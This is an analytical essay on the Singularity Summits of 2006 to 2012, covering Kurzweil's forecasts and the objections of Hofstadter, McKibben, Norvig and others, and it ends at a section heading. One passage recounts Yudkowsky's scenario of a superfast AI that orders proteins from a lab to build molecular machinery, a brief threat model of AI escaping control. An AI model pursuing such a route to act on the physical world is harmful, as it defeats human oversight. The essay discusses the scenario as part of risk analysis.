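# Scientists and sceptics as speakers at the Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2012

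## What were the Singularity Summits, and what was being claimed there?

The Singularity Summit was a public conference on artificial intelligence and the long-run future of technology, held every year from 2006 to 2012 in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York. Its main organiser was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian non-profit that studied how to make advanced AI safe. The "singularity" is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world in ways that present models can't predict. Many speakers thought such a point was coming, and some gave dates. The programme also included people outside this group, among them working scientists, an environmental writer and an economist. A few of these thought the idea was badly wrong, and others barely mentioned it.

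### The conference

Accounts of who started the series differ a little. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists three founders: the institute itself, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. In 2006, a blogger described the institute as the main force behind the first Summit, and Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, wrote in to correct him. Emerson said it was a Stanford event, which the university's Symbolic Systems Program had organised and the institute had only co-sponsored (Fight Aging!, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*). A year later, he told the press "I have created the summit" (Emerson 2007, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*). Both statements are probably fair. In 2006 Stanford was the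 host, Kurzweil's website and Thiel's hedge fund were among the co-sponsors, and Emerson and Thiel were to moderate, while from 2007 on the institute was clearly in charge.

The first Summit was free. The hall had about 1,800 seats, according to Upcoming's listing, *Singularity Summit at Stanford*. Two days before the event, the novelist Cory Doctorow, one of the speakers, reported in Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit at Stanford this Saturday* (2006) that it was full, with a waiting list. Tickets cost $50 in 2007. By 2009 they cost $498, according to Forbes (2009).

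| Year | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May | Stanford Memorial Auditorium |
| 2007 | 8–9 September | Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco |
| 2008 | 25 October | Montgomery Theater, San Jose |
| 2009 | October | New York |
| 2010 | 14–15 August | Hyatt Regency, San Francisco |
| 2011 | 15–16 October | 92nd Street Y, New York |
| 2012 | 13–14 October | San Francisco |

MIRI puts the usual attendance at over 800, but reports from some years give lower figures. Forbes reported more than 800 people in 2009, and The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012) advertised the same number for the last meeting. In 2007, Abate (2007), *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, expected more than 700, but the science journalist Ronald Bailey found about 600. His report, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), is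 among the fullest accounts of that year. The 2008 theatre was smaller, with a limit of 500 according to Klein (2008), *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, and TechNewsWorld's *Technological Singularity* estimated that about that many came. *The Singularity Summit 2010 (day 1)* (2010), by a blogger who attended, gave a figure of 600.

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a training organisation for business and government leaders where Kurzweil was co-founder and chancellor. Singularity University had first approached the institute in late 2011, as Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, recalled in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). The sale included the institute's name and web domain (Singularity University, 2012), so the institute announced a new name, MIRI, the following month (MIRI, 2013). Most of the money went into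 a fund for research on "Friendly AI", the institute's term for AI with goals that are safe for people. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser counted the Summit among the programmes through which the institute had spent twelve years on "movement-building", so the hosts who invited sceptics to speak also had a cause of their own to promote.

### One word, three claims

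Speakers used "singularity" in different senses, so some of their disputes at the Summits addressed claims the other side had not made. The organisers were also inconsistent. In 2006 the public listing defined the singularity as a horizon past which present models of the future become unreliable. In the press release for the same event, which Yudkowsky (2006) posted as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Kurzweil defined it as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. The first definition is about the limits of prediction, whereas Kurzweil, who makes very exact predictions, defined the singularity by the speed of change.

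Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the institute and its best-known researcher, tried to clarify this on stage in 2007. In an essay from the same month, Yudkowsky (2007) divided discussion of the singularity into three schools and gave each a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim.

Kurzweil's school is *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that people wrongly expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in the past, because each advance in technology helps produce the next and so change speeds up. Its strong claim is that progress also follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a new technology will arrive.

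The *event horizon* idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. According to Yudkowsky, as Bailey reported, Vinge came to it in the 1970s through a problem in his own fiction. He found it hard to write about a future with greater-than-human minds, since people would be to such minds as ants are to people. He compared that future to a black hole, whose boundary no outside observer can see past. *The future cometh* (2011), a report on the sixth Summit, quotes the opening of his 1993 essay, in which he calls the coming change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. The core claim of the event horizon is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all, just as you could not know where Deep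 Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move unless you played chess as well as it does.

The *intelligence explosion* is the oldest of the three. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965, in a passage that runamock, a user of the news site Slashdot, quoted when announcing the 2007 Summit. Good imagined an "ultra-intelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The institute's own research was largely about that condition.

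Yudkowsky's core claim for this school is that intelligence creates technology, which can in turn improve intelligence, forming a feedback loop. His strong claim concerns *k*, the average number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement in intelligence leads to. If *k* is below 1, the process dies out. At *k* = 0.9, for example, one improvement leads to about ten in total, counting the first, before the process stops. If *k* is even slightly above 1, the chain keeps growing, like a nuclear reaction past the critical point, until it meets physical limits. The strong claim is that *k* is above 1 and that the steps follow one another at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. The result would be a "hard takeoff", a very fast passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. Yudkowsky told the 2007 audience that a mind running a million times faster than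 a human one would get through a year's thinking in 31 seconds. In a five-minute talk from the same year, he described how such a mind might begin to act on the physical world. It would work out how proteins fold, email a DNA sequence to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, and use what comes back to build molecular machinery within days. Neither text estimates *k*, on which the strong claim depends.

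Yudkowsky's main point was that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, the strong event horizon claim rules out forecasts such as extending today's curve of computer power to 2099. Such a forecast also assumes that the curve will keep its shape after machines begin to improve themselves, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim.

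An objection can therefore refute one school without refuting the others. If progress in general is not speeding up, that damages Kurzweil's dates, but Good's argument doesn't depend on a growth curve and would hold even in a stagnant economy if somebody eventually built the machine. If superhuman minds are partly predictable, the strong event horizon claim fails, but little else changes. (A poor chess player can't guess Deep Blue's next move but can guess quite safely that Deep Blue will win.) If each gain in intelligence makes the next one harder, so that *k* stays below 1, there is no explosion, but computers may keep getting cheaper and machines may still slowly overtake people. Even a proof that machines can never think would not rule out every version, because Yudkowsky's versions of Vinge and Good both allow the smarter mind to be a human brain with a computer attached.

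Yudkowsky also complained of a fourth meaning, which he thought people picked up from bad journalism, of a "geek religion" whose followers believe that some huge unspecified thing is about to happen. One such mix-up involved the science journalist John Horgan, who spoke at the 2008 Summit. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan admits that an interview he did with Yudkowsky that year went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

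The institute's position was much darker than Kurzweil's. Before the first Summit, Yudkowsky told a reporter, in a piece that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, that the outcome could be "very, very good if we get it right" and very, very bad otherwise. In 2009 Anna Salamon, then a researcher at the institute, put its case to the audience as four claims, none of which depended on a predicted date or a smooth curve of progress. She said that intelligence can radically transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill us and destroy practically everything we care about, and that a controlled one could save us.

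### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil appeared at all seven Summits, once by video link, and much of what the sceptics said was aimed at him. His argument is a chain:

1. The amount of computing that a dollar buys doubles at a steady rate, and will go on doing so, because each generation of machines helps engineers to build the next. Ten doublings multiply the amount by about a thousand. If a doubling takes eighteen months, that is fifteen years.
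2. At some point a cheap computer therefore matches the raw processing power of a human brain. In 2007 Kurzweil told the Summit that a $1,000 laptop would have enough power to simulate a brain within fifteen years, which means by about 2022.
3. Scientists meanwhile reverse-engineer the brain: they work out how its parts process information, well enough to copy the methods in software.
4. The hardware and the software together give a machine that passes the Turing test by 2029. In this test a judge holds a typed conversation with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.
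5. The doubling continues, people merge with the machines, and by the 2040s "our civilization will be billions of times more intelligent". Kurzweil puts the singularity itself at about 2045.

In this version, as Bailey summarised it, people add so much computer intelligence to themselves that they in effect become the superintelligent AIs, rather than machines taking over.

By "intelligent", Kurzweil seems to mean "equipped with computing power". His figure of billions fits steady doubling, since thirty doublings make a billion and fit between 2006 and 2045 at one every sixteen months or so. Most critics attacked the step from hardware to intelligence. Engineers can measure the price of a calculation and plot it against time, but they can't plot progress in knowing which calculations amount to understanding a story or recognising a friend. A computer with the processing power of a brain still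 needs a suitable program to be intelligent. Kurzweil relies on brain science to supply it, and to keep his date he has to assume that brain science speeds up along with the machines it uses. If he is wrong about that, his dates are too early, perhaps by a long way, but showing that what he predicts will never happen would take a further argument.

Other believers predicted different dates. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, told the 2007 Summit that AI was almost certainly less than ten years away and quite likely less than five. No such machine existed by 2017. In 2009, Forbes found people who expected it to take another 40 to 100 years. Even Thiel, in the publicity for the 2007 meeting, conceded that people had long called AI imminent and that it was taking longer than many of them had thought.

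The first outsiders to respond, in 2006, were Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and Bill McKibben, an environmental writer. Peter Norvig, director of research at Google, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, spoke in 2007, and Horgan debated Kurzweil in 2008. The psychologist Gary Marcus spoke in 2009 and the biologist Dennis Bray in 2010. Tyler Cowen, an economist, argued in 2011 that growth had stalled. Speakers at the last Summit, in 2012, included the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker.

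## What did Douglas Hofstadter and Bill McKibben object to in 2006?

Hofstadter and McKibben both disagreed with Kurzweil at the first Summit. Hofstadter doubted that machines would overtake people within a few decades. McKibben argued that people should turn down much longer lives and greater powers even if technology could provide them.

### Hofstadter's earlier involvement

By 2006 Hofstadter had been arguing about this for some years. He took an interest around 1999, when Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Soon afterwards he set out his philosophical reservations in an essay, "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", according to a blogger who attended the Summit and described it in *Is the singularity near?* (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.)

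On 1 April 2000, Hofstadter held a free public symposium at Stanford. Callison-Burch announced in *Spiritual Robots Symposium* that its question was whether computers would outstrip people "intellectually and spiritually" in the next few decades. The speakers included Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems.

An audience member posted a long account of the day, describing two debates. The first was about how soon machines would reach human-level intelligence. Kurzweil and Moravec expected it fairly soon, while John Holland and John Koza, computer scientists known for evolving programs by a kind of simulated natural selection, expected it to take much longer. Holland said that researchers understood intelligence only slightly. He compared AI to fusion power, where fifty years of work and billions of dollars had not made up for the lack of a good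 enough theory. In the second debate, about danger, Joy wanted people to give up certain technologies before somebody used them to cause a catastrophe. Hofstadter had invited nobody who thought that intelligence requires a biological brain, so the speakers more or less assumed that machines could think in principle.

In 2006 the organisers gave him nearly the same question again. In the press release that Yudkowsky posted, they asked how likely it was that "a vast computational network of superminds" would eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades.

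### The 2006 talk

Hofstadter spoke second, after Kurzweil. His talk was titled "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". MIRI offers a recording but no transcript, and the bloggers who wrote about the talk gave it only a few sentences each. Their accounts make his general position clear but leave much of his reasoning unclear.

Kurzweil had just given the audience a set of dated forecasts, and Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* collects several reports of them. He predicted a $1,000 computer with the power of a brain by 2020 and, by the late 2020s, artificial blood cells that would let a person sit at the bottom of a swimming pool for an hour. He also predicted that within fifteen years medicine would be adding a year to life expectancy every year. That would have let a healthy person in 2021 hope to live more or less indefinitely, but it had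 not happened by then.

*Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot* gives the fullest summary of Hofstadter's response. The blogger who wrote it wasn't sure which year's Summit the response came from, but MIRI lists Hofstadter as a speaker only in 2006. According to the blogger, Hofstadter was sceptical about the short timescales, immortality, time travel and "hockey-sticks" (graphs that stay flat and then rise sharply), and thought claims like these were damaging the idea's credibility. But he also worried that mainstream scientists were not taking the core ideas seriously, and had not found any serious arguments against the more plausible possibilities.

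Part of Hofstadter's complaint was about his own colleagues. He thought the singularity was a claim with enormous consequences, which its supporters argued badly but nobody competent had yet taken the trouble to refute, and he did not think scientists could safely ignore it as obvious nonsense. *Is the singularity near?* described his call for much more rigorous discussion as his best point. It did not yet find much science in the ideas presented that day, but said Kurzweil might well be the most rigorous of the speakers apart from Sebastian Thrun of Stanford, who mostly talked about the driverless car with which his team had won a desert race.

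Hofstadter also made fun of uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer. Another attendee wrote in *Short Attention Span Theater* that Hofstadter used some original cartoons "to refute" Kurzweil's prediction that people would do this. The attendee did not describe the cartoons or the argument behind them. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who had also spoken at the 2000 symposium, raised a related objection around the same time. He argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that superhuman AI would not guarantee anybody's immortality, because a person's self might not be portable and intelligence alone might not be enough to defeat death quickly.

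### Does an exponential curve have a "knee"?

One audience member later recalled in an online discussion that Hofstadter had also pointed out a mathematical mistake by Kurzweil. By this account, Hofstadter said that an exponential curve has no "knee", because rescaling the axes moves the apparent knee somewhere else. The recollection is consistent with the blogger's summary, which mentions "hockey-sticks".

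The knee is where the curve seems to turn from nearly flat to nearly vertical, and Kurzweil did use the term. In *singularity is near* (2005), a blogger quotes him as writing that exponential growth starts out almost unnoticed but "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive". According to *Kurzweil @ Microsoft* (2005), he also told an audience at Microsoft that people often don't see exponential growth until a "knee point".

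The mathematics is short. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles once per unit of time, so that after *t* units it equals 2^t. Now look at the same curve *k* units later:

2^(t+k) = 2^k × 2^t

The right-hand side is the original curve multiplied by a constant. Moving ten doublings along, for example, multiplies every value by 1,024. If you chart the first ten doublings and the next ten separately, and scale each vertical axis to its highest value, the two charts will look identical apart from the numbers on the axes.

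The bend comes from the way people draw the chart. The last doubling takes up half the height and the one before it a quarter. The curve looks flat five doublings before the right-hand edge because it has reached only 3% of its final height. The knee therefore always seems recent, within the last few doublings. But if you extend the chart by ten more doublings, the point that used to be at the top drops to a thousandth of the height, well inside the flat part. The investor Steve Jurvetson, whom the blogger also quotes, had similarly observed that if you wait five years and plot the curve again, the apparent knee will have moved forward by five years. On a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling the same height, the curve is a straight line with no bend.

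Defining the knee as the point where the slope equals 1 doesn't work, because the slope depends on the units. If you count transistors in thousands instead of ones, that point moves about ten doublings later. An exponential curve does have a fixed doubling time, as Keith Duggar, a reader of the 2005 post, noted when he corrected the blogger's description of such curves as "scale-free". The doubling time measures how fast the quantity grows, but it doesn't single out any date.

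At the 2000 symposium, however, Kurzweil had talked about "double exponential" growth, in which the doubling time itself gets shorter. The identity above does not hold for such a curve, and its percentage growth rate rises over time. But the rate rises smoothly, so this curve has no knee either.

Hofstadter's point is correct, and it refutes the idea that you can see a special moment coming by looking at the chart. Kelly illustrated this by saying that if Benjamin Franklin had plotted the same graph in 1800, he would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. But the point does not refute the forecast that computing power will keep doubling. A quantity that doubles twenty more times will be about a million times larger, whether or not the line has a bend.

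### What Kurzweil answered

Ten days before Hofstadter spoke at the Summit, Kurzweil had already conceded the mathematical point in a reply to Kelly. *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006) agrees that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but argues that growth nevertheless becomes explosive once the curve reaches levels that transform the world. Kurzweil's example was the internet. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, doubled three times, from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network doubled three times again, from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and the consequences were profound even though the curve looked identical.

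I find no fault in this as far as it goes.

The internet mattered once tens of millions of people were on it. A reader of the 2005 post had already suggested defining the knee as the point where a technology begins to affect most people's daily lives. But that point depends on facts about people, so you can't find it by looking at the curve. Kurzweil therefore needs a separate argument for where the threshold for machine intelligence lies.

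For hardware, Kurzweil estimated that reproducing every region of the brain would take between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second, and he used the higher figure to be cautious. The two figures differ by a factor of 100, which is less than seven doublings. At eighteen months per doubling, choosing the wrong one shifts the forecast date by only about ten years. This is a strength of his method, because even a large mistake about the brain has a modest effect on the forecast.

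Software was harder. Kurzweil argued that the genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information once you remove the repetition, so the design of the brain must be about a billion times simpler than the brain itself. He expected scientists to work out the operating principles of its several hundred regions within about twenty years, or by roughly 2026. Neuroscientists are still a long way from that. A short genome does suggest that the design is finite and not hopelessly large, but it doesn't tell you how long the design will take to understand. (A short piece of computer code can be very hard to follow.)

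He usually answered people who found his timeline too aggressive by citing the Human Genome Project, which was supposed to take fifteen years. Halfway through, he said, it was 1% finished, and it did the other 99% in the next five years. Dick Lepre, a macroeconomics blogger who attended the Summit, reported this reply on Daily Kos and warned that he might have the numbers slightly wrong. The arithmetic is plausible, since going from 1% to 100% takes fewer than seven doublings. But the genome has a known length, so the project's scientists could tell what 1% of it was. Nobody knows what would count as 1% of understanding a brain, so nobody can tell how many doublings brain science has left.

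Kelly had also attacked Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events in biological and technological history. Both axes are logarithmic, and the time axis gives the number of years before the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, it seemed to show the singularity happening now. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid", because you can't extend a trend into the future on a logarithmic time axis. He was right, but for the same reason the chart doesn't support any date for the singularity. By his own account, it shows only that change sped up in the past.

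Kurzweil also denied that he was predicting anything infinite. An exponential curve becomes very steep but never reaches infinity, so it has no singularity in the mathematical sense. He wrote that he used the word to mean an event horizon, which is Vinge's sense and differs from the one he had given in the press release three weeks earlier.

He gave a follow-up talk at the Summit, and there were two panel discussions with questions. MIRI has these only as audio, and neither Lepre nor *Is the singularity near?* describes any exchange between Kurzweil and Hofstadter. The written replies answer the point about the knee, but they only partly answer the doubts about dates, because the dates depend on the software.

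### Not soon, and not welcome

In a 2007 interview, Hofstadter explained why he kept joining a debate he found "unsavory". He said Kurzweil's and Moravec's books were "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas", and that the rubbish was very hard to separate from the good ideas because both men were smart. He had made a similar point at the Summit, where he said somebody needed to do the sorting.

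In a second interview, which Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) publicised that June, Hofstadter said he thought Kurzweil was terrified of dying and that his "desperate hopes" clouded his scientific objectivity. He said that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass, it "would spell the end of human life". In a passage that *Hofstadter on AI* reproduces, he supposed that human-level AI would arrive eventually, though he couldn't say for sure. He would not want to be around when it did, and he was very glad that it was still a long way off.

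These remarks combine a forecast, "It will not happen soon", with a separate value judgement, "It would be terrible if it did". If events proved the forecast wrong, the judgement would still stand, and it would become much more urgent because Hofstadter would face something he dreaded within his own lifetime.

Hofstadter said that if researchers had come anywhere near human intelligence in thirty years, it would have made him fear "that our minds and souls were not deep". The inference is reasonable, since a mind that could be built in a few decades would have to be simpler than he had thought. He called his own position optimistic and Kurzweil's pessimistic because he thought Kurzweil's hopes for machines rested on a low opinion of the human mind.

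But this leaves Hofstadter open to the charge he made against Kurzweil. If we should distrust Kurzweil's forecast because he badly wanted the singularity to come soon enough to save him, we should also distrust Hofstadter's, because he badly wanted AI to stay far away. Neither wish shows that a forecast is false, but each is a reason to look harder at the evidence. Hofstadter's main evidence was his long experience of how inflexible programs were. In *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a 2023 interview in which he gave up his old view, he recalled that making rigid machines behave fluidly had once "seemed infinitely far away".

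### McKibben's case for refusing

McKibben's objection did not depend on any forecast about AI. He was best known for *The End of Nature*, his book on global warming and other damage to the natural world. *When is enough enough?* (2007) says it may have been the most effective call to environmental action since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. In 2003 he had turned to human engineering in *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age*. He came to see the two subjects as connected. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Bill McKibben interviewed by Marcy Darnovsky* presents climate change and human biotechnology as parts of one process, the technological transformation of the natural world, including people.

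McKibben's Summit talk was called "Being good enough". The organisers arranged for him to give it from Maine, as a life-size three-dimensional image on the Stanford stage. The *Roundup* quotes a live blog of the talk by a writer who disliked it. According to this writer, McKibben criticised "the immortalitists" and said we should aim to live rather than to live forever. He reported that people were less happy than they had been fifty years earlier, and complained that enthusiasts for technology always answer that "more is better".

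The live-blogger replied that the advice to "live" was a shallow platitude, since a person can try to live both well and long. He thought McKibben was attacking a straw man, because the futurists he knew cared as much about ordinary human relationships as about gadgets. He also said McKibben was confusing correlation with cause, because if happiness fell while technology advanced, something else may have been responsible.

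The last reply is fair. The argument also has a gap that the live-blogger didn't mention. Figures on happiness measure how good people's years are, whereas life extension is supposed to give people more of them. Even if technology has done nothing for happiness, eighty extra years at the present level might still be well worth having. To reach his conclusion, McKibben would have to show that the extra years would be worse, or that making them possible would spoil the ones we already have.

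McKibben could reasonably reply that living long and living well are compatible only if the means of living long leave the rest of life roughly as it was. Kurzweil also wanted people to merge with machines and become billions of times more intelligent, and it is hard to say whether friendship, work or raising children would mean anything similar to such beings. Kurzweil thought the things that mattered would carry over. He told the Summit that creating communities holds people together and that he "would like more time to partake of that". This responds to McKibben's contrast between living and living forever, but it assumes there will still be communities we would recognise.

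McKibben and Hofstadter probably had more support in the audience than you might expect. One blogger in the *Roundup* reported that the loudest applause went to the speakers with "the most reactionary views", and Lepre was stunned to find so many speakers and listeners afraid of the technology. Neither the blogger nor Lepre named the speakers he had in mind. Both favoured rapid progress, so they may have been quick to call a doubt reactionary, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the applause for it.

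Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised a more practical objection three days before the event. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) took McKibben to want a total ban on the radical new technologies. He thought a ban would be shameful, because the technologies could give everyone a much better life if used properly. He also thought it was politically impossible, because no one could persuade every government to adopt it. He wanted governments to regulate intelligent machines instead, with treaties for intelligent weapons like those for nuclear ones, and he was concerned that none of the speakers seemed likely to argue for this.

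The political objection is stronger against McKibben's refusal of some technologies than of others. A person can turn down a longer life on his own and keep whatever he valued about a shorter one, even if his neighbours choose differently. But if any one laboratory can start Good's intelligence explosion, everyone else's refusal would not prevent it, and McKibben would need the worldwide agreement that Hibbard thought he could never get.

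## What did the AI researchers Peter Norvig and Rodney Brooks say in 2007?

Norvig and Brooks, who both built AI professionally, did not share Hofstadter's wish that intelligent machines would remain far off. Brooks gave the keynote on the first day of the 2007 Summit and Norvig on the second. Both described the singularity as a period of time rather than a moment. Norvig doubted that progress was speeding up outside computing. Brooks was more comfortable with exponential forecasts, one of which proved very wrong, but he thought people and their world would change a great deal before any superhuman machine arrived.

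### Norvig's doubts about acceleration

Norvig called his talk "The history and future of technological change". According to *Google and Continuous Improvement*, a blog post by an audience member, he began with the predictions he was used to making at work, which were about gains of 1% or 2%. Predictions about general AI involve gains of 100% or more, and the people who make them disagree wildly. Some say we will all be dead in 100 years, and others that we will live to be 1,000. Some expect general AI within ten years, and others say it can't happen for another hundred.

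Norvig then went through some old forecasts that had failed. Bailey describes one that was too cautious. In his 1986 novel *The Songs of Distant Earth*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke imagined people 1,500 years from now deciding which books to save from a doomed Earth. Their starships could store only a few billion pages, and only one person at a time could search them, waiting tens of seconds for an answer. Norvig pointed out that twenty years after the novel, Google stored tens of billions of pages and answered tens of thousands of users in tenths of a second. Clarke was wrong by a factor of roughly ten on storage, a hundred on speed and ten thousand on the number of users. Clarke made a similar mistake soon afterwards. In *The Searchers*, bristoliver notes that Clarke was writing in 1987 when he had a character in 2061 suppose that a computer might need ten minutes to find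 one line of poetry in all of English literature.

If anything, this example supports Kurzweil's claim that people underrate exponential growth. It is a good reason to distrust cautious forecasts as much as bold ones.

Norvig used economic data as evidence against general acceleration. Farber (2007), in *Google co-evolving with the Web*, reports him saying that US output has grown exponentially at a constant rate, without any great acceleration due to technology. Bailey gives the world growth rate as 1.6% a year over the past century, and adds that Norvig found no acceleration in life expectancy either.

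Steady growth of this kind is still exponential. As CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* points out, a percentage per year is the natural measure of exponential growth. The doubling time at 1.6% is

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.016 ≈ 44 years

Output therefore grows exponentially, as computing power does in Kurzweil's account, but far more slowly than his doubling every eighteen months or so. Each doubling of output adds more than the last, so absolute growth does speed up. Norvig's point was that the percentage growth rate doesn't rise. If it did, the first doubling might take 44 years, the next 30 and the third 20.

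Bailey writes "global GDP", but Norvig almost certainly meant output per person. Growth of 1.6% a year multiplies a quantity nearly fivefold in a century. The world's population grew almost fourfold between 1907 and 2007, so if total output had grown at that rate, the average person would have been only about 30% better off at the end of the period. The true gain was much larger. As a figure for output per person, 1.6% is believable, and a little below the 2% a year that Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives for the leading economies since 1900. Open Philanthropy also found no sign that growth had sped up since then, so Norvig's claim about the twentieth century was sound.

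It is less clear how much we can learn about the future from the claim. Open Philanthropy also reports that growth rates rose a great deal over the past 10,000 years, and even over the past 300. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay by an economist, treats history as a series of abrupt changes that came with little warning, and suggests that human-level machine intelligence could bring another. If growth does come in long steady stretches with sudden jumps between them, we would expect to see a steady century in the middle of a stretch, and could infer very little from it about when the next jump will come.

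Norvig's figures also didn't undermine the institute's own argument. According to *Is technological change accelerating?*, Yudkowsky said in a Summit speech that he was agnostic about whether technological change was accelerating, and he named Thiel and Michael Vassar, who later became the institute's president, as people who doubted it. Several of the hosts were therefore not committed to the claim that Norvig disputed.

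He also ran a test on AI itself. He searched Google Scholar for papers from 1968 onwards that contained both "AI" and "unlike previous", to see how often researchers claimed to have done something new. He couldn't tell the early claims from the recent ones, and he concluded that the field was not on the verge of a major discovery. The test is ingenious but weak, because it measures how researchers advertise their work, and they have a reason to call it novel every year, whether or not anything important is happening.

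### Kurzweil's reply

Bailey reports that Kurzweil replied that his projections of accelerating progress were generally about information technology. Kurzweil also said that GDP figures don't account for how much more capable products have become. Bailey illustrates this with the Apple II, which cost $2,275 with 48 kilobytes of memory in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 money. A new iMac in 2007 cost $1,149, about a seventh of that, and was a far better computer.

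The answer about information technology is reasonable, but giving it means accepting Norvig's point, which was only that not everything grows at an accelerating rate. It also causes a problem for Kurzweil, who was forecasting a transformation of the whole of human life. A year earlier he had told the Summit that medicine would soon add a year to life expectancy every year, and life expectancy was one of the things Norvig had found growing steadily. Kurzweil's forecast of much longer lives depends on computing spreading through medicine and the rest of the economy and raising their growth rates too. That could happen, but the figures did not show it by 2007.

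The answer about quality is true, but it doesn't show that growth is accelerating. If statisticians miss a full percentage point of growth every year because products keep improving, output per person grows by 2.6% a year and doubles every 27 years instead of every 44. People are then much richer than the official figures suggest, but the growth rate is still constant. It would rise only if the amount that statisticians miss grew over time. That may have happened as computers spread, but Bailey doesn't report any evidence from Kurzweil that it did, and earlier generations also had large unmeasured gains from products such as electric light and antibiotics, which were worth far more to people than they cost. The answer also doesn't apply to life expectancy, which statisticians measure in years, not dollars.

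### What general AI would need

Norvig also gave the audience a list of what he thought researchers would need before they could build general AI. Farber and *Google and Continuous Improvement* report it in nearly the same words:

- Probabilistic first-order logic. First-order logic lets a program state general facts about objects and the relations between them, such as "every parent is older than their child". The probabilistic kind also lets it hold such facts with different degrees of confidence.
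- Hierarchical representation and problem solving. Norvig's example was vision, where a system goes from pixels to lines, from lines to faces, and from faces to people in a crowd.
- Learning, so that the system acquires all this from experience and programmers don't have to write it in.
- Lots of data.
- Online operation, which means that the system keeps updating itself as new data arrive.
- Efficiency.

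Norvig's list presents general AI as a combination of techniques that people were already working on, and nothing on it requires a new theory of the mind. But he did not expect the result to appear overnight, and he thought people would recognise it only with some hindsight. He illustrated this with the phrases "Artificial General Space Exploration" and "Artificial General Materials Science". Rockets keep getting better, but nobody expects general space exploration to arrive on a particular day.

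He said more in an interview that he seems to have given at the Summit. A computing blog reposted it on a page headed *2 Day Workshop on Rule Based Expert Systems* (2008). Asked about Kurzweil's forecasts, he said that "the data is not conclusive". He argued that we can measure how fast computers are improving, but can't assume that a certain number of transistors is equivalent to a certain number of neurons. Most of Kurzweil's critics attacked the same gap between hardware and intelligence.

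Norvig also argued, as the other critics mostly had not, that exponential growth in computing might not be enough because some problems are exponentially hard. If a problem of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps to solve, a computer that is twice as fast can handle a problem only one unit larger in the same time. Kurzweil expected computers to become about a billion times more powerful by the 2040s. That is about thirty doublings, which would raise the size of problem they could solve by only 30. Norvig said that nobody yet knew whether general intelligence was this kind of problem. Human brains suggest that it is not, since they manage general intelligence with a limited amount of hardware, but they don't show how much further a machine could go.

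Nor did he see exponential improvement in most of Google's own work. In machine translation, performance rose in a straight line as his colleagues added examples of language, and he expected it to level off eventually. Search was different, because a search engine was of little use until the web reached a certain size, and then it became useful for almost any query. (Kurzweil had said something similar about the internet in his reply to Kelly.)

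When the interviewer asked whether to expect a hard or a soft takeoff, Norvig chose a soft one. He said exponential growth means "the same percentage change every year", so he expected improvements to keep arriving much as they had. This is a fair reading of Kurzweil's curve, but it doesn't answer Good's argument, which was about what would happen once machines made the improvements. The percentage has stayed the same while people have been making them, so past growth can't settle that question. Norvig's better evidence was that there was no consensus on how to build a machine that would improve itself indefinitely.

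He compared looking for the singularity to reading a seismograph. He said he saw no signals yet, but that earthquakes sometimes come without warning.

### The list five years later

Norvig spoke again at the last Summit, in 2012. MIRI lists his talk as "Channeling the Flood of Data". By then you could compare his 2007 list with what researchers had built.

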